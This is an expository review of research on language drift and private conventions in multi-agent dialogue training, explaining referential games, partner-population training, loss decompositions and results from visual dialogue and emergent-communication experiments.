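# Training dialogue agents against many partners to prevent private conventions

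## How a pair invents a private code, and why more partners might stop it

A dialogue agent is a program that completes a task through conversation, such as booking a table, negotiating a price, or identifying one photograph among many by asking questions about it. Developers usually start by training the agent to imitate conversations between people. This teaches it to produce passable sentences but gives it little skill at the task, because it learns what people tend to say next without any feedback on whether the task succeeded. A second stage often follows, in which the agent converses many thousands of times with another program that plays the other party, and a learning algorithm makes it more likely to repeat what it did in successful conversations. The *task reward* measures success with a number that depends only on the outcome, such as whether the agent picked the right photograph,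 and not on the wording.

Two programs that learn from the same reward can develop a *private convention*, a use of words or signals that only agents that trained together understand. This happened with early visual dialogue bots. *Language drift* is the movement of an agent's language away from human usage during training on task reward. A single model can drift without a partner, as *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) reports for reasoning models, but a partner that is also learning can also cause drift through *co-adaptation*, in which speaker and listener adjust to each other's habits, so that they succeed together and fail with others.

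One proposed remedy is to train each agent with many partners, switching them at random, so that a code only one partner understands earns little reward. This is intuitive and easy to implement, but it may produce either language that people can follow or only a dialect that the training group shares, depending on details that are easy to overlook.

### The referential game

Much of the evidence comes from a laboratory task called the *referential game*. A speaker sees a target, such as a photograph of a crow, and sends a message to a listener, who tries to pick the target from several candidates. In *Dynamic population-based meta-learning for multi-agent communication with natural language* (Gupta, Lanctot and Lazaridou, 2021), both players receive a reward of 1 for a correct pick and −0.1 for a wrong one.

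Words are discrete choices, so the speaker learns by trial and error. The algorithm raises the probability of the words in a message if the listener picks correctly and lowers it if the listener picks wrongly. The listener's training is more direct because the target is known after the round. The algorithm can adjust the listener to give that candidate a higher probability the next time the same message arrives.

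The procedure consists of a target, a message, a pick and a reward, and no step compares the message with what a person would have written. If there are four possible targets (a crow, a gull, a heron and a duck) and four words, there are 24 ways to give each bird its own word. All 24 earn the full reward, and English is only one of them. The philosopher David Lewis described the ancestor of these games in 1969. *Learning Compositional Negation in Populations of Roth-Erev and Neural Agents* (Todd, Steinert-Threlkeld and Potts, 2020) describes an optimal scheme in his version as "simply an arbitrary assignment of symbols to states". Even if an agent starts with good English, the reward does nothing to stop it from switching to another of the 24 schemes.

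Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, showed what such a code can look like. Their answering agent saw one of 64 objects, each with a colour, a style and a shape. The questioning agent had to find out two of the three attributes over two rounds of talk, and both agents received the same reward. When each agent had 64 symbols available, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and assigned whole objects to pairs of symbols. For example, 14 followed by 31 meant a filled red triangle, and so did 40 followed by 1. The pair scored almost perfectly on the objects it had trained on but 25.6% on new ones, which had no entry in its code. The experiment shows that a pair can earn near-perfect reward with an unreadable language, but it doesn't measure how fast drift happens, because these agents did not start with English.

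### The arithmetic of a second partner

A *partner population* is the set of partners an agent meets in training, and *partner switching* means changing the partner between episodes or batches, usually by random draw. The standard recipe is to draw one speaker and one listener, let them play a batch of games, update both, and repeat until every pairing has stopped improving. *On the role of population heterogeneity in emergent communication* (2022) lists three assumptions behind this recipe: all speaker-listener pairs are equally likely, the agents differ only in their random starting points and their history of games, and no agent has any information about which partner it is facing.

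Suppose an agent can talk in two ways. Using a private shorthand, it scores 1.0 with a partner who knows the shorthand and 0.2 with anyone else, who can do little more than guess. Using plain English, it scores 0.9 with everyone, because ordinary words don't always separate the candidates. These figures are made up, but others would give the same pattern as long as the shorthand beats English with partners who know it and does badly enough with the rest. If one of N equally likely partners knows the shorthand, the agent's average score using it is 0.2 + 0.8/N.

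| Number of partners | Shorthand, one partner knows it | Plain English | Shorthand, all partners know it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

With a single partner, the shorthand scores 0.1 more than English, so training for reward favours it. With two or more partners, English scores much higher if only one of them knows the shorthand. If a share *s* of the partners knows it, the shorthand averages 0.2 + 0.8*s*, which exceeds English's 0.9 only when *s* is above seven eighths. In a population of fewer than eight, every partner would have to know the shorthand for it to score higher.

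This argument for the remedy is correct given its assumptions, the key one being that partners who don't know the shorthand never learn it. That holds for a *frozen partner*, whose parameters do not change while the agent trains, but not for a *learning partner*, which the algorithm updates along with the agent. Each time the agent tries the shorthand on a learning partner, the partner does badly, and its training then nudges it towards reading the shorthand correctly. This happens even if the agent rarely uses the shorthand, because an agent that learns by trial and error keeps trying unlikely messages. Once all the partners have learned it, the shorthand earns 1.0 whatever N is (the last column of the table), and English again earns 0.1 less.

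Whether this happens depends on relative speed, which the example can't settle. While most partners don't know the agent's shorthand, the reward discourages using it, and if the agent drops it faster than the partners learn it, the agent keeps using English. Adding partners makes this outcome more likely. A population might therefore delay a private code, and a delay could be enough within a fixed training budget. Gupta and colleagues are less hopeful about populations whose membership never changes. The members of such a group initially differ only because of their random starting points. They hypothesize that, with enough capacity and training, those differences fade until all the agents have adapted to one another and "converge to the same ad-hoc conventions". This is a plausible conjecture about why earlier populations had coped with simple artificial languages but not with natural language.

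Training with many partners can produce a *shared dialect*, a private convention that the whole training population understands but outsiders do not. An agent that uses one will perform well on every test within its group, because it can communicate with everyone there. *Human-compatible language*, by contrast, allows a person who took no part in the training to do the task, as reader or as partner.

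An agent can also earn 1.0 with every partner without a common code, if it can recognise each partner and keep a separate shorthand for each. Thomas, Santos-Rodríguez and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-lingual agents through multi-headed neural networks*, built agents of this kind. Four speakers and four listeners played a game in which each player saw a handwritten digit and the listener had to give the sum. After 75,000 episodes everyone changed partners, and after another 75,000 they went back. Ordinary agents had overwritten their old code by then, and their reward dropped sharply when they returned to the first partner. The modified agents, which had a separate output layer for each partner, kept both codes. The resulting languages were all different, so switching partners created more private conventions, and their number grew with the number of possible pairings.

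Verma (2020), in *Emergence of Multilingualism in Population based Referential Games*, got a similar effect more simply, by giving an ordinary speaker agent that travelled between two communities one extra input identifying the community it was in. On a measure of divergence that is zero for identical usage, the speaker's own usage diverged by 0.24 within a community and by 4.74 between communities. The game had only five symbols and five kinds of image, and Verma calls the results preliminary.

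### What the listener's loss is made of

The example is a special case of an identity that Rita, Pietquin and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication*, derive for Lewis's games. They work mainly with a variant in which the listener reconstructs the object instead of picking it from a line-up, and they extend the analysis to picking in an appendix.

Objects *x* turn up with frequency $p(x)$. The speaker sends message *m* about object *x* with probability $\pi(m\mid x)$. On receiving *m*, listener *j* gives each object a probability $\rho_j(x\mid m)$, and its loss is $-\log\rho_j(x\mid m)$ for the true object: zero if it was certain and right, large if it gave the truth little chance. For any speaker there is a best possible listener, which Bayes' rule supplies:

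$$\rho^{*}(x\mid m)=\frac{p(x)\,\pi(m\mid x)}{\sum_{x'}p(x')\,\pi(m\mid x')}$$

We can call this the correct reading of that speaker, because it is what *m* indicates given how that speaker uses it, regardless of its dictionary meaning.

The rest is one line of algebra. Write $-\log\rho_j$ as $-\log\rho^{*}+\log(\rho^{*}/\rho_j)$ and average over objects and messages:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log\rho_j(x\mid m)\right]=H(X\mid M)+\mathbb{E}_{m}\,D_{KL}\!\left(\rho^{*}(\cdot\mid m)\,\|\,\rho_j(\cdot\mid m)\right)$$

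The term $H(X\mid M)$ measures ambiguity, the uncertainty about the object that remains for someone who reads the message perfectly. The term with $D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures misreading, which is how far the listener's reading is from the correct one. It is zero only when the two match. Rita and colleagues call these terms the information loss and the co-adaptation loss, respectively.

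Suppose the target is equally likely to be any of four birds: two different crows, a gull and a heron. A speaker limited to the words "crow", "gull" and "heron" says "crow" half the time, which leaves one bit of uncertainty about which crow it means, so the average ambiguity is 0.5 bits. A listener who reads English misreads nothing, so ambiguity plus misreading is 0.5 bits. A speaker with four nonsense words, one per bird, has no ambiguity, but a newcomer who spreads its guesses evenly over the four birds has a misreading of 2 bits. Once the newcomer has learned the words, its misreading is zero, and the total is half a bit lower than with English.

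For N listeners who all hear the same speaker, average the identity:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}\left[-\log\rho_j\right]=H(X\mid M)+\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}_{m}\,D_{KL}\!\left(\rho^{*}\,\|\,\rho_j\right)$$

Ambiguity depends only on the speaker, so averaging over listeners does not change it. If one listener in N knows the nonsense words, the average loss is 0 bits for N = 1, 1 bit for N = 2 and 1.33 bits for N = 3, the same pattern as in the table, while the loss for English is 0.5 bits for every N. But when every listener has learned the speaker's code, each divergence is zero, and so is their average, for any N and any code. The loss then consists only of ambiguity, which is lower for a precise private code than for a slightly vague natural language.

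This derivation assumes one speaker. In *Revisiting Populations in Multi-Agent Communication*, Michel, Rita and colleagues (2023) considered a listener that hears many speakers and can't tell them apart. Its best strategy is to blend the correct readings of all its speakers. The listener will sometimes be wrong if two speakers use the same message for different objects. But if their messages never clash, it can understand every speaker perfectly, even when they use entirely different languages. So hiding the partner's identity doesn't force a population into one language. Michel and colleagues conclude that the population as a whole optimises an objective of the same form however many agents there are. This result describes the end state of training, assuming that listeners have enough capacity and that training reaches the optimum. They say any benefit from sheer numbers has to come from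 what happens earlier in training, or from some further change to the objective.

The path there does matter, as Rita and colleagues showed by measuring the two terms separately in a single pair. Their objects had six attributes with ten values each, giving a million combinations, and the agents trained on 4,000 of them. The researchers froze the speaker and trained a fresh listener on its messages until the listener stopped improving. The fresh listener's remaining loss measured ambiguity, and any additional loss by the original listener measured misreading. Ambiguity soon fell to about zero on all objects, while misreading kept falling on the training objects but rose on the others. The two agents had adapted to each other only on the objects they trained on.

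The researchers then restarted the listener after every update of the speaker and stopped its training each time before it overfitted. The score on unseen objects, measured with another new listener, rose from 0.58 to 0.95. For the speaker, a listener that keeps starting over is somewhat like a stream of new partners, so this is decent evidence that newcomers push a speaker towards a code that is regular and easy to learn. It isn't evidence about English, because the messages were strings of ten arbitrary symbols throughout.

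### What to ask of an experiment

For any experiment with partner populations, the identity suggests checking whether the partners were frozen or learning, what tied the language to human usage, and who tested it.

If the listener is frozen and can't change its reading, the speaker can shrink the misreading term only by talking the way the listener already reads. When the listener learned its reading from people, the speaker should therefore use English, but in practice it doesn't always. In *Dialog without Dialog Data* (2020), Cogswell, Lu and colleagues trained a questioner to identify a secret image by questioning an answerer, which they had trained on human questions and answers and then frozen. They compared ordinary training on task reward with a version that had several safeguards for the questioner's language. With nine images and nine rounds of questions, the ordinary questioner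 found the image 78% of the time and the guarded one 53%. But the ordinary one had drifted into questions like "sweetest meters what is the color?". Its perplexity, which measures how improbable its questions are under a language model trained on human ones, was 40.66, compared with 2.55 for the guarded questioner.

A frozen answerer can't learn a code, but it returns an answer to any string, and the questioner, which is still learning, can discover which odd strings draw useful answers. The answerer has fixed responses to a vast number of sentences that no person would write, and those responses reflect the network's quirks rather than English. This may be the better argument for using several partners, because a string that happens to draw a useful answer from one frozen network should draw a useless one from another if their quirks differ. Networks with the same design and training data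 may well share quirks.

The reward doesn't tie the agent's words to human usage, so something else has to. The ordinary questioner of Cogswell and colleagues only imitated people before the reward stage, which sets where the agent starts. Gupta and colleagues keep returning to a limited set of human descriptions throughout training, so that imitation counters drift as it occurs. The guarded questioner's safeguards included freezing the part of the agent that turns an intention into words, so task reward could change what the agent asked about but not how it worded a given intention. Many population studies have no tie to human usage because their agents start from meaningless symbols, so they can show whether a group comes to share a code but not whether populations preserve English.

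A *self-play score* measures how well an agent performs with the partners it trained with, or with a copy of itself. It does not distinguish a private convention from human language, because agents can score well with either. It can also overstate how well the agents understand each other. *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025) describes groups of three in which the receiver did not grasp what the sender meant in 44% of early successes, though this fell to 6% with training. A *cross-play score* measures performance with partners from a separate training run, and is much harder to raise through a private convention.

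Agents can communicate far better with familiar partners than with unfamiliar ones. Michel and colleagues arranged 20 speaker-listener pairs in a ring and trained each only with its immediate neighbours, using photographs as targets. Under standard training, accuracy was 97.09% between agents that had trained together and 5.41% between agents that had not. This was a milder test than true cross-play, because even the strangers belonged to the same population and were linked by a chain of common partners. The ring was a deliberately extreme layout. If every agent trains with every other, the population contains no strangers, so testing within it cannot reveal a shared dialect.

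A good cross-play score doesn't prove that the language is human-compatible, because two runs that start from the same English-speaking model could drift in the same direction and still understand each other. Proof requires tests with people, and the results depend on what those people are asked to do. Cogswell and colleagues first asked people which of two questions was more understandable. The guarded questioner did about as well as the same model before any training on the dialogue game (people preferred its questions 24.8% of the time and the untrained model's 26.2%, and otherwise called them equal). Then they had people answer the questions in a live game. The guarded questioner found the right image 69.39% of the time and the untrained one only 22.92%, since the untrained model's questions were readable but did little to narrow down the choice. The questioner that had drifted found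 the right image 44.90% of the time, although it had beaten the guarded one when both played nine rounds with the frozen answerer.

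## One questioner with three answerers in visual dialogue

Agarwal, Gurumurthy and colleagues (2019), in *Community Regularization of Visually-Grounded Dialog*, tried partner switching on agents that had already learned English from people. They reasoned from human communities, where each person talks to many others every day. A separate private language for each of them would be extremely inefficient, so people keep to the common one even when it is somewhat less efficient for a given conversation. Twins, however, often develop a private language. Agarwal and colleagues argued that dialogue agents with several partners would also have to conform to the common language. They named this effect *community regularization*, after the machine-learning term for anything that keeps a model from fitting its training conditions too closely.

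The agents were small recurrent networks, which large language models have since replaced, so the scores are of historical interest. The design still matters because something other than the remedy could explain the results, even though they look like a clear success for it.

### The image-guessing game

*Learning Cooperative Visual Dialog Agents with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Das, Kottur and colleagues, 2017) introduced the game and most of the training method. A questioner and an answerer both read a one-sentence caption, such as "Two zebra are walking around their pen at the zoo", but only the answerer sees the photograph. In each of ten rounds, the questioner asks a question, the answerer replies, and the questioner guesses the 4,096 numbers that a standard image-recognition network computes from the photograph. To score a guess, the researchers sort all the test photographs by how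 close their numbers are to it and record the true photograph's rank.

The reward for a round is the amount by which the guess improved. If $\hat{y}_t$ is the guess after round *t*, $y$ is the true list of numbers and $\ell$ is the distance between two lists, both agents receive

$$r_t=\ell(\hat{y}_{t-1},y)-\ell(\hat{y}_t,y)$$

Suppose the guess from the caption alone is at distance 10, and three rounds of dialogue bring it to 8, then 8.5, then 7. The rewards are 2, −0.5 and 1.5. They add up to 3, the total improvement, because the intermediate distances cancel. Das and colleagues gave a reward after each round because a single reward at the end would not separate the useful exchanges from the useless ones. Both agents learn their wording from these rewards by trial and error, like the speaker in a referential game. The part of the questioner that turns the conversation into a guess instead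 learns directly from the error in that guess.

This reward also doesn't depend on the wording. When Das and colleagues ran the game on toy objects with meaningless symbols, the two agents made up their own code, in which X asked for the colour and the reply 1 meant purple. The researchers wanted the agents to use English for photographs, so they began with the usual imitation stage, called *supervised pretraining*. Their dataset, VisDial, contains conversations between pairs of people about photographs, each with ten questions and answers. Over 15 passes through the data, the questioner learned to predict the next human question and the answerer learned to predict the next human answer. The two agents did not interact during this stage.

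A sudden change from imitation to reward could disrupt the agents' learning, because one bad question or answer spoils the rest of a conversation. Das and colleagues therefore used a *curriculum*, a schedule that changes the training task gradually. In the first pass after pretraining, the agents learned the first nine rounds of every dialogue from the human transcript and only the tenth from the reward. Each later pass switched one more round to the reward, until the agents learned all ten that way. Das and colleagues found both pretraining and the curriculum crucial for any meaningful exchange.

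### Drawing a partner for every batch

Agarwal and colleagues followed this method with modified networks and a larger edition of VisDial, which gave them about 82,000 photographs for training and 40,000 for testing. Their pair of agents still drifted into ungrammatical and incoherent talk. In a dialogue about two men playing frisbee in a park, for example, the questioner asked, "do you recognize the guy and age is the adult?", and the answerer replied, "you couldn't be late teens, his". The question combines two requests, perhaps to get more information from a single round.

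In their remedy, the Multi-Agent Dialog Framework, Agarwal and colleagues copied either the answerer or the questioner after pretraining, so that there were three of one and one of the other. For each batch of photographs, the program picked one of the three copies at random. That copy and its partner held a full ten-round dialogue about each photograph, and both learned from the rewards. Agarwal and colleagues compared a single pair, one questioner with three answerers, and three questioners with one answerer, and gave each setup the same total training time. They did not try several questioners together with several answerers.

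To measure how closely the answerer still followed human usage, they used a test that comes with VisDial. Each human question has 100 candidate answers, one of which a person gave. The answerer ranks the candidates by the probability it gives each one, and the score is the reciprocal of the human answer's rank (1 for first, 1/2 for second, and so on). The average over all questions is the *mean reciprocal rank*. An earlier version of the paper, *Mind Your Language* (Agarwal, Gurumurthy and colleagues, 2018), also lists how often the human answer came first or in the top five.

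| System | Mean reciprocal rank | Human answer first | In top five | In top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised pretraining only | 0.610 | 34.74% | 57.67% | 72.68% |
| Single pair | 0.459 | 16.04% | 54.69% | 72.34% |
| One questioner, three answerers | 0.601 | 34.83% | 57.47% | 72.48% |
| Three questioners, one answerer | 0.590 | 33.59% | 57.73% | 72.61% |

Reward training in a single pair more than halved the share of questions on which the answerer ranked the human answer first. Training with three partners on either side avoided almost all of this loss. Even in the single pair, the human answer stayed in the top five nearly as often as before, so the answerer could still mostly identify plausible human answers and had mainly changed which answer it ranked first. That change is enough to ruin a conversation, because an agent tends to produce the answers it ranks first.

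The published mean reciprocal ranks are too high to fit the other published figures. The supervised answerer ranked the human answer first 34.74% of the time, in the top five 57.67% and in the top ten 72.68%. Its mean reciprocal rank would be highest if every human answer not ranked first took the best rank these percentages allow, which is second, sixth or eleventh. That gives about 0.51, but the published value is 0.610. The other three systems also exceed their maximums (the single pair's maximum is about 0.41), so the published numbers can't be ordinary mean reciprocal ranks, and comparing them with other researchers' scores is unsafe. Comparing the four systems with one another is probably fine, because their first-place percentages fall and recover in the same way as the published mean reciprocal ranks.

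The researchers also checked whether keeping to English had made the groups' guesses worse. The supervised agents' guesses got steadily worse over the ten rounds, because during pretraining neither agent had seen the other's clumsy sentences. The guesses of all three reward-trained systems held steady, so on this measure the groups kept the benefit of training together. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that switching partners preserved the language without harming the task.

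Finally, 61 people read dialogues about 102 randomly chosen photographs and ranked the four systems from 1 (best) to 4. Those who judged the questions saw the caption, and those who judged the answers saw the photograph as well. The table gives the average ranks.

| What the judges ranked | Supervised only | Single pair | One questioner, three answerers | Three questioners, one answerer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
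| Relevance of questions | 1.97 | 3.57 | 2.20 | 2.24 |
| Grammar of questions | 2.16 | 3.67 | 2.24 | 1.91 |
| Coherence, by judges of questions | 2.08 | 3.73 | 2.34 | 1.83 |
| Relevance of answers | 2.09 | 3.77 | 2.28 | 1.84 |
| Grammar of answers | 2.20 | 3.75 | 2.05 | 1.98 |
| Coherence, by judges of answers | 2.09 | 3.64 | 2.35 | 1.90 |

The single pair was significantly worse than every other system on every measure. The average ranks are close to the 4 it would get if it always came last and the 2 each of the others would get if they were equally good. The other three mostly did not differ significantly, although the group with three questioners beat the group with three answerers on the relevance of answers and on coherence. Agarwal and colleagues read this as a sign that switching can "effectively eliminate any losses to human intelligibility". That claim is a bit strong, because a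 modest loss could go unnoticed with about 50 rankings per measure, and ranks can't show how good the best dialogues were.

Still, the main observation seems sound. A group that had moved to a shared dialect by the end of training should have ranked human answers lower, and these groups hardly did. It is harder to say why they stayed close to English and whether they would have continued to.

### Whether the extra partners pull towards English

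Agarwal and colleagues offer a short derivation to explain the effect. Let $y^{(i)}$ be the questioner's guess after a dialogue with answerer *i*, and $y^{gt}$ the true list of numbers for the photograph. With N answerers, they write the questioner's error as

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(y^{(i)}-y^{gt}\right)^2=\left(y^{(1)}-y^{gt}\right)^2+\sum_{i=2}^{N}\left(y^{(i)}-y^{gt}\right)^2$$

The term for answerer 1 is what a single pair would minimise. The paper calls the rest a regularization term imposed by the other answerers, and splits the reward part of the training objective in the same way. From this it concludes that the framework "can be seen as a form of regularization".

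The algebra is correct but would hold for any sum. Each term compares a guess with a photograph, and none contains a human sentence. A code that all three answerers share makes every term at least as small as English would, as the identity of Rita and colleagues implies. The derivation also adds the other partners' terms to the usual loss, but in practice the program draws one answerer per batch. On average, the questioner therefore minimises the mean of the three terms, and the other answerers' terms replace two thirds of the weight on the first answerer's term.

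Some regularizers pull a model toward a fixed reference point, as a penalty on distance from the pretrained model does. In this framework, the reference point is the other answerers, which also change during training.

A more convincing version of the argument depends on where the copies begin. All three answerers start with the same pretrained weights, so drawing one at random makes no difference in the first batch. They grow apart because each then sees different photographs and happens to try different words. If one of them picks up an odd phrase this way, the questioner gains little from adapting to it, because two thirds of its conversations are with answerers that never picked it up. Switching answerers therefore discourages odd usages that arise by chance in one copy. The copies still share, at first, the English they started with.

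Using three answerers gives much less protection against changes that affect all the copies alike. If the reward favours putting two questions into one sentence, it does so with every answerer. If the pretrained network responds usefully to some strange string, all three copies start out responding the same way. The single questioner also talks to every answerer, so it can use a phrase that works with one of them on the other two, and they will learn it.

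The bots got their English from two sources, the pretrained weights and the human transcripts in the curriculum. In the 2018 version, the researchers credit the transcripts with helping to keep the bots coherent. The single pair had the same transcripts and still drifted, so the transcripts can't explain the difference between the systems, but they may have made the groups' task much easier. On the published schedule, the reward governs all ten rounds only in the last of the ten mixed passes, and then training stops. Nobody knows how the groups would have talked after another 50 passes on reward alone. Gupta and colleagues expect a fixed group trained that way to settle on its own conventions.

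### A third of the updates each

The design has a confound that Agarwal and colleagues do not discuss. All the systems trained for the same total time, and the program drew one of three copies for each batch, so each copy trained on only about a third of the batches. If the reward's share grows by one round per pass, it governs 55% of the rounds over the ten mixed passes, the equivalent of 5.5 full passes. Each copy in a group would have received about 1.8 of these. An agent with a third of the reward training would probably stay closer to the English it started with, however many other copies were in its group. This is an inference from the design, since no measurement in the paper separates the effect of the number of partners from that of the number of updates.

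The two groups provide a partial check on whether agents kept their English only because they trained less. Each group contains one agent that had no copies and learned from every batch, so a shortage of its own training can't explain why it kept its English. The lone answerer in the group with three questioners received as many updates as the answerer in the single pair, yet it scored 0.590 against 0.459. Judges also ranked its answers as more relevant than those of the three answerers who had shared their updates (1.84 against 2.28, where lower is better). The lone questioner's questions averaged 2.20 for relevance, against 3.57 for the single pair's.

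The lone answerer's result might be due to its partners' having trained less. Its three questioners each changed at about a third of the usual pace, so for most of the run it received questions that were still close to the pretrained ones. Co-adaptation requires both sides to change, so even a single slow partner could hold it back. A simple control would be to train a single pair in which one agent skips two out of every three updates. If the pair's score stayed near 0.6, the number of partners would have little to do with the result. It would also help to train the groups three times as long, so that every copy received as many updates as a member of the single pair. Agarwal and colleagues report neither control.

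Related experiments suggest that a slow partner is not enough to prevent drift. A frozen partner is the slowest possible one, and Cogswell and colleagues saw their unguarded questioner drift badly with a frozen answerer. Das and colleagues trained an answerer with a frozen questioner and got a mean reciprocal rank of 0.428, the same as when the questioner was also learning. But there was hardly any drift to prevent, since the supervised answerer scored 0.436. Continuing to train the answerer on human answers alongside the reward helped slightly, raising the score to 0.437. So in the experiment of Agarwal and colleagues, the random draw may well have helped separately from the slowness of the partners, but how much is unknown.

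### How far a single pair drifts

The small drop from 0.436 to 0.428 raises a more basic doubt about how much the earlier bots' language had drifted. Agarwal and colleagues write that reward training quickly led those bots away from natural language, but Das and colleagues reported nearly the opposite about their final agents, which "do not deviate off English". They showed people 16 photographs and a dialogue and asked them to pick the photograph being discussed. The correct photograph ranked 3.70th on average in people's guesses with the supervised agents' dialogue and 2.73rd with the reward-trained agents' dialogue.

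The sample dialogues fit this result. In a dialogue about two people on skis, the supervised questioner asked five times in ten rounds whether they were wearing goggles. The reward-trained one asked about trees, buildings and snow, and repeated itself less. The *Learning Cooperative Visual Dialog Agents with Deep Reinforcement Learning Supplement* (Das, Kottur and colleagues, 2017) shows occasional breakdowns alongside the good answers. When a person asked what else was in a kitchen photograph, the reward-trained answerer produced "Toilet, toilet, toilet and top of toilet paper". But most of its sentences were ordinary English.

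Two teams trained a single pair by nearly the same recipe, but one pair barely changed while the other got much worse. The networks and the edition of the dataset differed, and either could be responsible. Agarwal and colleagues give one score per system and no spread over repeated runs, so it is hard to tell whether severe drift was typical of their set-up or this pair was unlucky. They measure the whole benefit of switching partners against that pair, so the benefit would have been much smaller if the pair's score had dropped less.

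It is also unclear whether the pair's broken English was a private convention in the sense used here, which requires both agents to understand it. Agarwal and colleagues say that such a pair comes to understand each other much better, but their retrieval scores give this little support. If the odd sentences carried information, the accuracy of the questioner's guesses should have risen from round to round, but it stayed flat for all the reward-trained systems. Agarwal and colleagues suggest this is because recurrent networks tend to forget earlier input. A questioner that relied on the caption and paid little attention to the answers could produce the same result. In that case, the strange wording might be plain deterioration that neither agent understood.

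Chattopadhyay, Yadav and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating Visual Conversational Agents via Cooperative Human-AI Games*, tested directly for a private code by swapping partners among the agents of Das and colleagues. They counted the guesses that a team needed to find the right photograph in a pool. The reward-trained questioner needed 4.7 guesses on average with both the answerer it had trained with and the supervised answerer, which had never learned from it. The supervised questioner needed 5.6 with the supervised answerer and 5.3 with the reward-trained one. A private code would have made the reward-trained questioner do worse with the answerer that hadn't learned it. The improvement apparently came from better questions, which either answerer could handle.

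Agarwal and colleagues made no such swap, either within their systems or with agents from a separate run. Their judges read finished transcripts, and nobody conversed with the bots. A reader can tell whether an answer is grammatical and fits the photograph, but not whether the answers would help a person who can't see it. When Chattopadhyay and colleagues had people question the answerers live, the people needed 7.19 guesses with the reward-trained answerer and 6.86 with the supervised one, a difference well within chance, although reward training had clearly improved the bots' scores with each other.

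## Groups that invent a code from scratch

The visual dialogue bots began with English, which made it hard to tell a private code from decayed English. Agents that begin with meaningless signals avoid this problem because their signals have only the meanings the agents give them. Experiments with such agents can test whether meeting many partners leads a group to share one code, as the argument for partner switching assumes.

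### Two agents that misunderstand each other and always succeed

*Successful Misunderstandings* describes a small game in which agreement can fail without anyone noticing. A sender sees a red or green light and sends a signal to a receiver in another room, who can't see the light but can open or close a switch. Each color has one correct action, such as opening the switch for red and closing it for green. Both agents receive 1 if the action is correct and −1 if it isn't, but neither knows which action goes with which color. The sender never sees the action, so the two agents share only the signal and the reward. The researchers chose this extreme setup to imitate mixed groups of people and machines that perceive the same situation very differently.

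Every agent plays both roles. When it sends a signal, it adds the reward to a running total for that signal and that light. When it receives one, it adds the reward to a total for that signal and the action it took. The higher the total for a choice, the more likely the agent is to make it again. The sending and receiving totals are separate, and nothing in the learning rule connects them.

Suppose A sends "ba" for red and "du" for green, and B correctly opens the switch on "ba" and closes it on "du". When B sends, it could use the words the same way. But it could also send "du" for red and "ba" for green, as long as A opens the switch on "du" and closes it on "ba". Every round would still earn the full reward, but A would send "ba" for red and respond to "ba" with the action for green. If A inferred the rule from its own habits, assuming that each word has one meaning, it would wrongly conclude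 that red calls for closing the switch.

A little notation shows when this can happen. Let $s_A$ be the word A sends for red and $r_A$ the word on which A opens the switch. A's messages to B succeed if $s_A=r_B$, and B's messages to A succeed if $s_B=r_A$. With two words there are four ways to satisfy both equations, and in two of them $s_A$ differs from $r_A$. Now add a third agent, C, and let everyone meet everyone. A talks to B, C talks to B, and C talks to A, so

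$$s_A=r_B=s_C=r_A$$

A must now use the same code to read messages as it uses to send them. The same is true of B and C, so all three share one code. If B and C are never paired, the link between $r_B$ and $s_C$ is missing, and A can again send in one code and read in another.

The results matched the predictions of these equations. The researchers ran each experiment 1,000 times, with 10,000 rounds for the original group and 10,000 more after changing who met whom. Besides the reward, they recorded how often the receiver responded to a signal the way the sender would have.

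| Original group | Reward | Receiver acts as sender would | Change | Reward after | Receiver acts as sender would, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 agents | 1.00 | 49% | A third agent joins | 0.80 | 70% |
| 3 agents, all meeting | 0.99 | 98% | A fourth agent joins | 0.99 | 99% |
| 3 agents, two of whom never meet | 0.99 | 50% | Those two start to meet | 0.71 | 69% |

The 49% for pairs averages two opposite outcomes. In about 40% of the runs, the receiver almost always acted as the sender would have, and in another 40%, the crossed pairs, it almost never did. Both kinds of pair earned perfect reward until a newcomer joined. Pairs with a shared code then returned to full reward, but crossed pairs did not. In a crossed pair, A and B send different words for red, so when there are only two words, a newcomer can interpret only one of the two agents correctly. Because rewards run from −1 to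 1, the average of 0.80 means that 90% of rounds still succeeded.

A larger group does not by itself prevent private conventions. The researchers also split four agents into two camps of two and let each agent meet only members of the other camp. About half of these groups ended up with crossed codes, and the average reward fell to 0.68 once all four agents could meet one another.

*Successful Misunderstandings* concludes that a shared code requires at least three agents and that every agent must be able to meet every other. The second condition appears stricter than the equations require. Five agents in a ring, each meeting only its two neighbours, would also be enough, because a chain of equations around an odd number of agents returns to the first agent in its other role. An arrangement fails if it splits the agents into two groups and each agent talks only to members of the other group.

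The failure to recover may be partly due to the learning rule. Agents gradually stop experimenting with random signals over the first 5,000 rounds, and by the time the newcomer arrives, their old totals contain thousands of rewards. Agents that kept experimenting, or gave more weight to recent rounds, might repair a crossed code. But agents can't tell from the reward that a repair is needed until something changes.

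### Listeners that learn several codes at once

Many experiments with neural networks divide the population into agents that only speak and agents that only listen. Michel and colleagues showed that random pairing need not produce one language in such populations, because listeners can learn several. Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues measured how far these populations diverge (*Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, 2026).

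In the game, two agents look at the same scene of two to ten images or colours. The speaker refers to one of them with a single symbol from a set of 100, and the listener points to the one it thinks the speaker means. If the listener is wrong, it learns which one was right. The speaker gets a reward of 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so a failed round leaves the speaker unchanged. Ten agents trained for two million rounds, with a random pair playing each round.

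They measured *conventionality*, the probability that two agents picked at random would use the same symbol for the same target in the same scene. If $u_w$ of the N agents use symbol *w*, this probability is

$$\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{w}u_w(u_w-1)$$

If seven of ten agents use symbol 12 for a certain face and three use symbol 40, the conventionality for that scene is (7 × 6 + 3 × 2)/90, or 53%. It is 100% if all ten use the same symbol and 0% if they use ten different ones. The researchers averaged this measure over 1,000 scenes that the agents had not trained on.

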